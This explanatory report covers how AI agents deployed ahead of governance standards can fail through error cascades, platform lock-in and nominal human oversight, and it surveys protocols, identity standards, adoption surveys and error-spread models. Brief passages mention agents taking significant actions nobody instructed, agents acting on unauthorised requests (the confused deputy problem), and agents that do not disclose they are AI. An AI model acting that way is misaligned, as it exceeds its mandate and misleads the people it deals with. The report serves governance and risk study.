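# How AI agents could fail when deployed before governance and interoperability standards exist

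## AI agents, and the rules and common standards they lack

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observe the result, and repeat until the task is done. Companies and governments already use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and renew trade licences. They began using them before anyone had settled who is responsible for an agent's actions, how people should supervise it, or how agents from different makers should identify and communicate with one another.

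Deployment under those conditions can go wrong along three failure pathways. A failure pathway is the chain of steps from a condition of deployment, through a failure, to harm. First, errors can spread when agents accept an earlier agent's mistake and build on it. Second, an organisation can become dependent on one company's platform or one protocol (an agreed format and procedure for exchanging messages) when it arranges its work around it and then finds that leaving costs more than staying, even if a better option exists. Third, human supervision can become a formality when agents produce more decisions than their reviewers can examine, or when the reviewers lack the information, skill or authority to stop a bad one.

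### How an agent works, and what a second agent changes

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a contractor who asks a company's all-purpose assistant for a flight to Sydney for a conference next week and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The model first plans, working out that it needs the conference dates and an address before anyone can book anything. It then acts by running a web search, and observes the results. Once it has the dates, it repeats the cycle to find the venue. If a search fails, it can try another approach, which a fixed script could not.

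The model only produces text. Software called the harness runs a loop that turns this text into actions and the outcomes back into text for the model. The harness can also pause the loop at a checkpoint until a person approves the next step. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and any memory. Reid and colleagues use the loop to distinguish agents from other programs, so a program that sends a model one prompt and files the answer is not an agent. They add that "plan" and "reason" are shorthand for patterns in the output and do not imply understanding or intent.

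In the Sydney example, the assistant passes the request to a second agent, which makes the booking. A *handoff* is the point where one agent passes work or information to another. The two agents form a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. Two agents that edit the same calendar are also connected, even if they never exchange messages.

The trip goes wrong at the handoff. The assistant writes an accurate plain-text summary, but it contains no departure airport or fare class because the contractor never gave them. The booking agent assumes, as is usually true, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose a structured handoff, using a form with named fields. The booking agent would then find the airport and cabin fields empty, stop, and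 send the assistant back to ask. They concede that the plain-text handoff may look like plain bad design. The form would also expose only missing information, so a wrong airport in the right field would pass unless something else checked it.

Some of the safeguards offices use for handoffs between people also work for agents, such as giving each role the fewest permissions it needs and having different people request and approve a payment. Others fail because agents act faster than a person can step in, and because dismissal and personal liability do not deter software. An organisation can also start many copies of one agent from a single specification, so that every copy has the same flaw, whereas a large group of employees would not all make the same mistake at once.

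When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely linked agents by design, except in coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Office agents also interacted through shared documents and codebases. A few selected firms cannot show how common connected agents are across the economy, but their account suggests that many multi-agent systems come about without anyone deciding to build one.

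### Four practices of governance

Governing an agent means deciding what it may do, monitoring what it does and taking responsibility for the result. Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder to carry out once agents interact.

*Attribution* assigns causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents that produced it and to their principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act. For a single agent, good records are mostly enough. With several agents, somebody has to reconstruct the sequence of actions from separate logs, and sometimes no single action is at fault. Even when the sequence is clear, people can disagree about who is responsible. @IT's *「48ドルの返金が4800ドルに」 AIエージェントの暴走を止める、本番運用の勘所* reports a hypothetical case that Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation presented at a conference in Tokyo in September 2026. A customer-service agent owes a customer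 $48 but refunds $4,800. The order data correctly gives the amount as 4,800 cents, but the model drops the word "cents" when it calls the refund tool, and the tool treats the number as dollars. When Jones asked who did it, most of the audience blamed the team that ran the agent. She answered that the model did it, but that the team has to bear the responsibility.

*Authorisation* means making sure that each agent acts under a mandate from a principal. This is harder when agents delegate to one another. An agent that starts another should pass on only some of its own permissions, and somebody has to withdraw them when the job ends. Agents also tend to act as if someone upstream has approved the requests they receive. In the travel example, the booking agent may have permission to buy any fare on the company's account, while the contractor is allowed to buy only the cheapest. If the booking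 agent acts on the contractor's request without checking, the contractor can get a fare it has no permission to buy. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

*Oversight* means keeping agents' activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. Each added agent gives them more decisions and more communication between agents to follow. *Evaluation* establishes whether a system is fit for its purpose, before deployment and throughout its life. Testing each agent separately is not enough. Both travel agents would probably have passed separate tests, because the assistant summarised the message faithfully and the booking agent bought a valid ticket that matched the text it received.

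### Who can set the rules

How much of this an organisation can do depends on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent and can rewrite any instruction, read any log and switch any agent off. Examples include the contractor's assistant, the booking agent and a trial by the Australian telecoms company Telstra in which agents detect a network outage and move critical applications to working hardware. A system stays in this tier even if the organisation rents the underlying model from a supplier, because Reid and colleagues count supplier and customer as jointly deploying one agent.

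In the second case, several organisations take part under a shared framework. Suppose the booking agent buys its tickets on a marketplace where airlines run sales agents, and the marketplace operator's terms bind everyone. The company still governs its booking agent, but it can't inspect an airline's agent or correct its instructions, and the airline wants a higher fare. Any control the company has over the airline's agent depends on the marketplace's rules and the operator's willingness to enforce them.

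The third tier is the open environment, where no common authority exists. The booking agent searches the web and finds a small hotel whose agent offers a room. Nobody vouches for that agent or for the company behind it. Reid and colleagues would distrust agents by default here and have every interaction contained and verified, though participants can voluntarily adopt common standards and build the public infrastructure to support them.

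Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, but they also warn that a customer or supplier who starts using an agent brings an independently governed one into a system designed for people. A company that put a chat assistant on its website for human customers can therefore end up dealing with unknown agents without having chosen to, and perhaps without noticing. For externally facing systems, it is probably safer to recheck the tier from time to time than to decide it once, at the design stage.

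### What agents need in common to work together

*Interoperability* is the ability of agents and services from different makers to work together without custom connections. It has commercial value because it reduces the work of connecting products. If ten agent products each need to reach fifty services, companies may have to build five hundred custom connections. With a common protocol, they would need sixty implementations, one for each product and each service.

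Two agents that work together need to agree on four things: the format of messages, the meaning of their contents, how to identify the sender, and how to prove that the sender has authority for what it asks. The best-known protocols deal mainly with message format.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents connect to tools. A service that supports it lists its tools, describing each one and the inputs it takes, and the agent's software sends calls in a matching format. According to Avaya, a maker of call-centre software, MCP spread quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published it in November 2024, and its competitor OpenAI had adopted it across its products by March 2025, with Google DeepMind soon after. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The Agentic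 AI Foundation had almost 150 members by March 2026, including Avaya, which describes the foundation's stewardship of MCP as vendor-neutral.

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets AI agents communicate with each other. Google published it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes a "card", a machine-readable description of its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress reports and a result, and neither sees how the other works inside. A2A uses ordinary web login methods and leaves each receiving agent to decide what a caller may do. The card's description of an agent's skills comes from its publisher and may be wrong.

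Both protocols leave *shared meaning* largely to the people who build on them. In Jones's refund, for example, a tool that takes a number as input will accept 4,800 even if the unit is wrong. A field for the currency unit would catch that error, but the companies on either side have to agree on the field first, and then on what counts as a refund, a working day or a confirmed booking.

*Identity* is a weaker area than one might expect, given how long computer security has dealt with it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, describes people routinely giving agents their own passwords and access keys. The service that receives them then can't tell the agent from its owner, and it records the agent's actions as the owner's. MCP lets software ask the user for more input during a task, and NIST's specialists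 point out that this feature could also be used to collect passwords. The protocol includes a warning to developers against that use but doesn't make it impossible.

Existing standards provide much of what is needed for agents used inside a company. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without giving up a password, and to SPIFFE, which issues identities to pieces of software. Consumers' agents are harder to handle because the business that receives a request doesn't control the agent or how it identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says that work is still in its early phases.

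A newer proposal, the Agent Name Service, ties each agent to an internet domain that its operator owns. The operator proves control of the domain and receives certificates for the agent, and the registration goes into a public log. A system that gets a request can then check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it, and that the agent holds the matching key. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* reports that the service has joined the foundation. Eleven organisations take part, and people from GoDaddy hold three of the five seats on the first steering committee, though the charter limits any company to less than half the seats once elections take place. The service establishes an agent's identity, but the receiving system must still decide what the agent may do.

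That last question belongs to the fourth layer, *proof of authority*, which is the least finished. In November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing public infrastructure can answer what a government service must ask before it lets an agent act. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* gives her ratings:

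| What the service needs to establish | Rating |
|---|---|
| That the person approving the action is who they claim to be | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| That someone may represent a company | Weak |
| That this particular action falls within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

These ratings are one specialist's judgements about countries in general, given in a webinar. Some countries are further along. Finland, for example, runs a service that lets others check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. Still, the order of the ratings is plausible. Governments developed national identity systems to establish who a citizen is, and have had little reason to make them record that a citizen's software may renew one licence, once, for a fee below some limit.

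According to Eichholtzer, an adequate record of an agent's authority would name the principal, the party granting the authority and the party acting on it. It would also set out the permitted acts and their limits, whether several people must act jointly, the grant's validity and current status, and whether the agent may pass the authority on. A service could keep such records itself, query an official source that does, or accept a digitally signed document that the agent carries. Governments are already deploying agents before these arrangements are in place. Abu Dhabi runs a service that renews trade licences and disability cards before they expire, and citizens in Ukraine can request income certificates from a government agent by chat.

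### Law, guidance and drafts in December 2026

Very little of what governments and standards bodies have produced on AI agents is binding on those who deploy them. The existing binding rules mostly apply to model developers instead. California law and the European Union's AI Act impose duties on developers of the most capable models, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains, while the comparable federal process in the United States is voluntary.

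The AI Act also contains duties for "high-risk" systems that come much closer to requiring attribution and oversight, since they include record-keeping and human supervision. The Act sorts systems by use, so an agent that screens job applicants would fall under these duties and one that books flights generally would not. Most of the duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A European employer that deploys a screening agent this winter will therefore do so about a year before the first postponed duties apply.

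Older law remains in force in the meantime. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at the firm K&L Gates, told an industry conference that credit-card rules currently provide the legal protection for people whose agents make fraudulent purchases. There is also a body of law on delegation, which lawmakers and courts developed for estate agents and other human representatives. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports her view that trust in agents will need regulation in the long term.

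Most of the official work has gone into voluntary guidance, above all at NIST, which began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's stated worry was "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The first products were requests for information. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how companies might identify agents, which standards they could adapt, and what support they saw for new protocols such as MCP. About 650 responses arrived. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, has said that standards are normally much more mature by the time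 the centre starts this kind of project.

On 27 October NIST published ten principles drawn from those responses in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Booth and three co-authors (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have an identity separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be logged in a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. A practice guide will show companies how to apply them, with worked examples built from commercial products, but it has not yet been published.

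*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published the same month by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. It is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. The title follows an executive order that told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Published frameworks for assessing deployment risks, such as Singapore's, are also voluntary.

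International standards are at an earlier stage. On 9 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents, with the backing of 54 governments (ITU, 2026). The group scheduled its first face-to-face meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris and its second for late January 2027 in Geneva. According to ITU, the group's reports and specifications are not ITU Recommendations, the agency's name for its standards. They go to a permanent study group, which may later turn them into standards. The proposers of the Agent Name Service submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main internet standards body, but such drafts have no formal standing there.

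Debora Comparin, one of the focus group's chairs, wants to avoid repeating what happened with digital identity for people, which still functions poorly across borders after years of work. Technical standards would solve only part of that problem. They can specify how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects them and how breaches are penalised. The UN General Assembly will discuss that division of responsibilities at an informal plenary on 15 December 2026, which is meant to build support for further talks in May 2027. The World Bank advises governments to start sooner by choosing a single transaction and testing it from when authority is granted to when it is withdrawn.

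## Surveys: how far deployment has run ahead of governance

Common rules for AI agents are mostly voluntary, postponed or still in draft. Whether deployment has run ahead of governance therefore depends on how widely companies use agents and what controls they and the developers have set up themselves. Surveys measure use fairly well, but controls much less reliably.

### Use of agents in companies

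The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of the 595 respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Another third said it was piloting or experimenting with them. The rise is probably too large to be chance in a group of this size. Among the 1,035 respondents at smaller organisations, the share scaling agents stayed at about 22%.

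McKinsey counted an organisation as scaling agents if it had reached that phase in at least one business function, so a bank that relies on agents only at its IT help desk would be part of the 40%. The survey described agents to respondents as systems built on foundation models that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Across organisations of all sizes, only 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, the most common function, and 3% in manufacturing.

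IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the respondents came from 97 nations and that McKinsey weighted their answers by each nation's contribution to global GDP. Of the 1,490 who answered a question about using AI in their own work, almost three quarters were executives or senior managers. Such people know what their company has bought, but they may not know which agents the staff have connected to which systems, and they may overlook agents that arrived in an update to office software.

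Survey respondents' reports about the present are probably more reliable than their forecasts. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026, 14% reported that it had.

The survey is much less informative about controls. Tinkoff and colleagues asked which risks organisations were "working to mitigate", including unauthorised or unintended actions by AI, so the answers report effort and don't show whether a control exists or works. A respondent could truthfully tick that box if a committee had discussed the risk, or if engineers had tested a way to stop every agent within a minute.

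One result suggests that the fastest adopters are not the most careless. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 "high performers", respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. In most business functions, they were more than three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents. They were also much more likely to report work on preventing unauthorised actions. Companies may build up controls as they deploy, but people enthusiastic about their company's AI programme may also answer every question about it favourably. Answers from 92 self-selected respondents are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

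### What developers disclose about safety

Companies that buy an agent rely on its developer for much of what they know about its safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that could pursue a broad goal with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on their own, and take actions that change things in the world. The agents also had to be publicly available and usable without engineering skills. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code; five worked mainly in a browser or on a user's device; and thirteen were platforms that businesses use to automate workflows.

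Staufer and colleagues searched websites, documentation and published papers for information on 30 agents, with 45 fields for each agent and 1,350 in all. They found nothing for 227 fields, about one in six. Gaps were much more common among the 240 safety fields, which cover matters such as guardrails, testing by outsiders, and sandboxing (confining an agent to an environment where its mistakes can do little damage). They found no public information for 135 of these, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent.

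Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed an absence, so "None found" doesn't show that a developer skipped a test. They ran no tests of their own. They also recorded only information about the agent itself, so a developer that had tested the underlying model at length and published the results could still be marked "None found". I think this strict standard is defensible, because tools and memory give an agent ways to fail that a test of the model alone would miss.

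Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. Fewer than a quarter responded, and four of the 30 offered substantive comments. Some of the blanks may therefore reflect tests that a developer ran but did not report. This hardly helps buyers, who cannot tell an agent that passed a private test from one that nobody tested.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents could do and little about how developers managed their risks. The two editions used different criteria for including agents, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure has improved. The newer edition is about a year old and leaves out specialised products, such as legal analysis tools, and agents that companies build for internal use.

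Staufer and colleagues also found that most of the agents do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. This helps explain how a business could deal with unknown agents without noticing.

### How far companies have connected their agents

McKinsey's figures count agents whether or not they are connected, but a *cascading failure*, in which errors spread between agents with growing consequences, can only happen among connected agents. A thousand agents that each draft letters for a different employee could all make separate mistakes without causing a cascade.

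Industry consultations by Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 found that few agents were connected by design, and that companies tightly restricted agents that dealt with outsiders. Companies gave these agents high-volume work and little discretion. One typical agent extracted information from documents that customers submitted. Another answered customers' questions by following a handbook, and refused when it found no relevant source. Agents used inside the company had more freedom, but mostly on work whose results a person could review or, for code, a program could check.

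When several agents did handle one customer's request, they usually worked in sequence. A router agent read the query and passed it to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. The specialist typically received the whole original context, sometimes along with a structured form. In the Sydney example, the booking agent would have had the contractor's own message as well as the assistant's summary, so it would have been more likely to notice that nobody had named a departure airport.

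This is fairly strong evidence against claims that large cascades through companies' own agents are imminent, because an error cannot travel far through a system with two agents and one handoff. The evidence also qualifies the premise that deployment has outrun governance. Companies worried about their reputation, and financial firms subject to existing regulation, had limited what their outward-facing agents could do. They seem to have given up some usefulness to keep those agents roughly within what they could govern.

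It is unclear how far this holds beyond the companies consulted. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice, and companies willing to discuss their controls are probably more careful than average. Reid and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot, not a forecast. They also expect that connecting agents across business functions would make companies more efficient, which gives companies a reason to connect them later.

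Errors can already spread through some routes, including parallel coding agents and shared documents. Consumers have also begun to use broad, highly autonomous agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which they can install without approval from a risk department. Reid and colleagues report that these agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

Many agents could also fail together without being connected. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. This is close to a *model monoculture*, in which many agents use the same or similar models and so are prone to the same mistakes. A flaw in one model could cause the same error at hundreds of companies on the same day. Better handoffs between agents would not help, because the error would not have spread from one agent to another.

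### What experts expect from multi-agent systems

Researchers have turned to expert opinion because there are few large connected systems to observe. In a Delphi study, each expert on a panel answers privately and gives reasons. The researchers then show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers in another round. Anonymity is meant to let them learn from one another without deferring to the most senior member.

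For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For multi-agent risks, 109 said they had the relevant expertise.

The multi-agent risks category includes conflict and collusion between agents, new security vulnerabilities, and a lack of shared information and trust, as well as cascading failures, so a rating for the category is not a rating for cascades alone.

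Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including rights, privacy and the environment. Two of them give an idea of the magnitudes:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
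| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe. False information ranked fifth, with a mean severity of 3.44 if nothing changes, so the mean for multi-agent risks is at most that, about halfway between substantial and severe. With pragmatic efforts, the mean severity of every risk fell by at least 0.36 points, which puts multi-agent risks at no more than about 3.1. In that scenario, the average probability of a catastrophe from multi-agent risks by 2030 was between 5% and 10%.

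That probability may reflect a general worry about AI, or a reluctance to answer close to zero, as much as any judgement about connected agents. The panel put all 24 risks above 5%, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than for others. The average also hides how much the experts disagreed. A mean of 7% could come from a panel that broadly agrees on 7%, or from one in seven experts answering 50% and everyone else answering zero. Saeri and colleagues report that, in rating severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

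The experts' written comments show part of why they disagree about multi-agent risks. One regarded multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks, which could be handled with measures such as transparency and controls on the agents deployed. Another expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents while coming to depend on them so heavily that nobody could switch them off to find the fault. The first expert assumes people will still be able to inspect and stop such systems once they rely on them, an ability the second expects them to lose.

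They also disagreed about responsibility. One expert wanted infrastructure providers to ensure that sensitive calls between agents and tools are authenticated, since those calls pass through their services. Saeri and colleagues treat the dispute over these providers as largely a matter of values, because it depends on how much blame should go to a company that supplies the means of a failure without directly causing it. More data on failures would therefore not resolve the dispute.

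At least one expert changed their mind between rounds. After reading the others' comments, this expert changed their rating of education from minimally vulnerable to multi-agent risks to "highly vulnerable", reasoning that tutoring agents could reinforce one another's errors across course materials. The change could mean the method worked as intended, or it could be due to conformity, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove.

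The panel was more worried about governance. Saeri and colleagues included a separate category for rules and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI development, and the experts gave it an average probability of catastrophe of about 14% if nothing changes. They assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the wider public were the most exposed.

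Saeri and colleagues caution that all these probabilities summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in tournaments have given probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people.

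Testing the experts' beliefs against experience would require knowing how many multi-agent systems have been deployed and how many of those failed. McKinsey's survey counts respondents whose companies use agents, and Reid and colleagues describe practices without estimating how common they are. Incident reports can add examples of failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of deployments.

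## Theory: how one agent's error spreads to others

Even without knowing how many multi-agent systems are deployed, we can reason that their failure rate depends on how often each step is right, how many mistakes a checker catches, and how many other agents accept a wrong output.

### Errors in a chain

Suppose an insurer's agents handle a claim in 20 steps, and the payment is right only if every step is right. If each step is right 99% of the time, the payment is right 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. At 95% per step, that falls to about 36%.

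*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same calculation to estimate how many steps a model can complete without a mistake. With a step accuracy of p, the chance of completing t steps correctly is pᵗ, so a model has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 14 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues see this as good news, because a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps but lets a model finish jobs ten times as long.

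The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent, and that no later step corrects an earlier mistake. Real chains violate all three assumptions, which can make them more or less reliable than calculated.

Some steps are harder than others. If 19 of the insurer's steps are right 99.9% of the time and one, reading a handwritten form, is right 80% of the time, the payment is right about 78% of the time. A checker that catches and repairs 80% of mistakes raises this to 94% if the insurer puts it after the handwriting step. Putting one after each of the other 19 steps instead would raise it only to 80%.

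Later steps can also repair earlier mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of agents that reuse one another's output, notes that later agents may preserve, soften, correct or amplify an early false claim. If each step after a mistake has a 10% chance of correcting it, the insurer's 99% chain pays the right amount about 92% of the time instead of 82%. A later agent can correct a figure in a file, but not a payment that has already left the account.

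Mistakes often come in clusters. If one claim in a hundred contains a scan so poor that every step gets it wrong, and every step handles the other claims correctly, the whole chain is right 99% of the time, just like each step. But one mistake can also make others more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a table, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made afterwards. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

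### What a checker adds

A checker can be a person, a program or another agent. Suppose a worker gets each step right 99% of the time. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the worker's mistakes, 0.2% of steps still go wrong, and a chain of 20 steps comes out right about 96% of the time. If the checker catches and repairs 40%, the chain comes out right about 89% of the time.

| Accuracy of each step | 20 steps, no checker | Checker catches 40% | Checker catches 80% |
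|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 89% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 54% | 82% |

A checker might catch only 40% of the worker's mistakes because it has the same blind spots. Suppose half the mistakes come from a weakness in the model both agents use, such as misreading a certain kind of chart. The checker misses all of those, and if it catches 80% of the rest, it catches 40% overall. More checkers on the same model would hardly help. Even if together they caught all the remaining mistakes, the chain would still be right only about 90% of the time. Two independent checkers that each catch 80% of mistakes would raise that to about 99%.

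Checkers can also introduce errors. If a checker catches 80% of mistakes but turns one right answer in 200 into a wrong one, the chain of 99%-accurate steps comes out right about 87% of the time, and most of the benefit of checking is lost.

Very long chains can work if each step has a good check. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in more than a million steps without a mistake. For each step, the system collected at least three answers in parallel and chose among them by vote. Without voting, a system that got each step right 99% of the time would have essentially no chance of completing a chain that long without an error. The method suits work that can be divided into small steps with one right answer each. Voting is harder for tasks like summarizing a customer's complaint, because no two summaries will have the same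 wording. Three copies of a model with the same blind spot may also vote for the same mistake.

### When errors spread across a network

In a network, an output may go to several agents, and each can pass it on. Let k be the number of agents that read each output, and a the chance that a reader accepts a wrong output and repeats it. One wrong agent then leads to k × a more on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number.

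If each output has three readers and each reader accepts a wrong output 30% of the time, the reproduction number is 0.9. The first wrong agent misleads 0.9 others on average, those mislead 0.81, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 agents including the first. With four readers per output, the reproduction number is 1.2, so each round of errors is on average a fifth larger than the last until the network begins to run out of agents that haven't seen the claim.

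Whether a single error spreads depends heavily on chance. If four readers see each error and each has a 30% chance of accepting it, about a quarter of errors are accepted by no one, and about 60% in total eventually die out. The rest spread widely. A company could therefore watch several errors disappear on their own and wrongly conclude that its network is safe.

In small networks, the risk of an outbreak rises gradually around the threshold. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them repeated a false claim. In one set of simulations, outbreaks occurred in about 5% of runs at a reproduction number of 0.64 and about 20% at 1.20.

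This simple calculation gives each wrong agent one chance to mislead its readers, but agents may repeat a claim for many rounds or give it up. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models both possibilities. In each round, an agent that holds a false claim has some chance of passing it along each link and some chance of dropping it. If all agents have the same number of links, an error grows at first when the chance of passing it on, multiplied by the number of links, is greater than the chance of dropping it. When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to errors they had planted, they estimated a 37% to 92% chance of passing a claim along each link and a chance of 2.5% or less of dropping it. With values like these, an error would grow at first in practically any connected network. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than an agent's own mistakes, so these values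 may not hold for ordinary work.

The average number of readers per agent can also understate how far an error spreads. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with 25 workers that have no contact with one another, and 30% of readers accept a wrong output. The average agent has fewer than two readers, so an error would mislead fewer than one agent on average. But a mistake by the coordinator would reach all 25 workers and mislead seven or eight of them.

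Jamshidi (2026) estimated an overall reproduction number of 1.08 in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*. The number was highest, at 1.21, for networks in which a few agents have most of the links. A defence that checked claims against outside sources, gave unreliable agents less weight and isolated the worst of them lowered these figures to 0.81 and 0.92, respectively. The system had only six agents and ran for five rounds, which is too few to show whether an error would keep growing at 1.08.

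Removing links slows the spread of errors but also leaves agents with fewer answers to compare. Niu and colleagues calculate this trade-off for 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. If every agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, it needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With the amount of contact per link they assume, such a network stays below the threshold only if agents accept fewer than about 52% of the false claims they receive. If agents accept two thirds, no network can both reach 90% accuracy and stay below the threshold. They also assume that the agents' answers are independent. Agents that share a model would need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, and might never reach it.

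Adding links between agents does not always make it easier for an error to take hold. If an agent has a fixed allowance of messages to divide among its readers, each new reader leaves fewer for the others, and the reproduction number stays the same. Limiting total messages can therefore be an alternative to limiting connections.

Niu and colleagues also tested the multiplication with six copies of the model grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. They planted a false answer in one copy. As they increased the number of neighbours from two to four to five, the average number misled rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. The share of neighbours that accepted the false answer stayed at one third because of the experiment's design. The instructions stated how reliable each copy's own source and its neighbour's report were, and they ranked the report higher for two of the six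 copies. The model followed these rankings every time. The experiment confirms that errors increase with the number of neighbours, but it doesn't measure how readily agents accept mistakes that other agents make on their own.

### What makes agents accept and repeat errors

An agent that receives an odd figure will often build on it, whereas an employee might query it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as 105K. A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices. A planning agent then moves workers from other products, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks and extra warehouses. The error reaches only three more agents, but each commits more of the company's money. A reproduction number counts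 the agents that are wrong, so it does not measure this growth in cost.

*Free-text handoffs* make such acceptance more likely, because almost any sentence counts as valid input. In another of their examples, an agent that manages a power network reports that a substation is "now stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean that engineers have fixed the substation, and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. A form with a "status" field would prevent this only if its options distinguished "out of danger" from "ready for full load".

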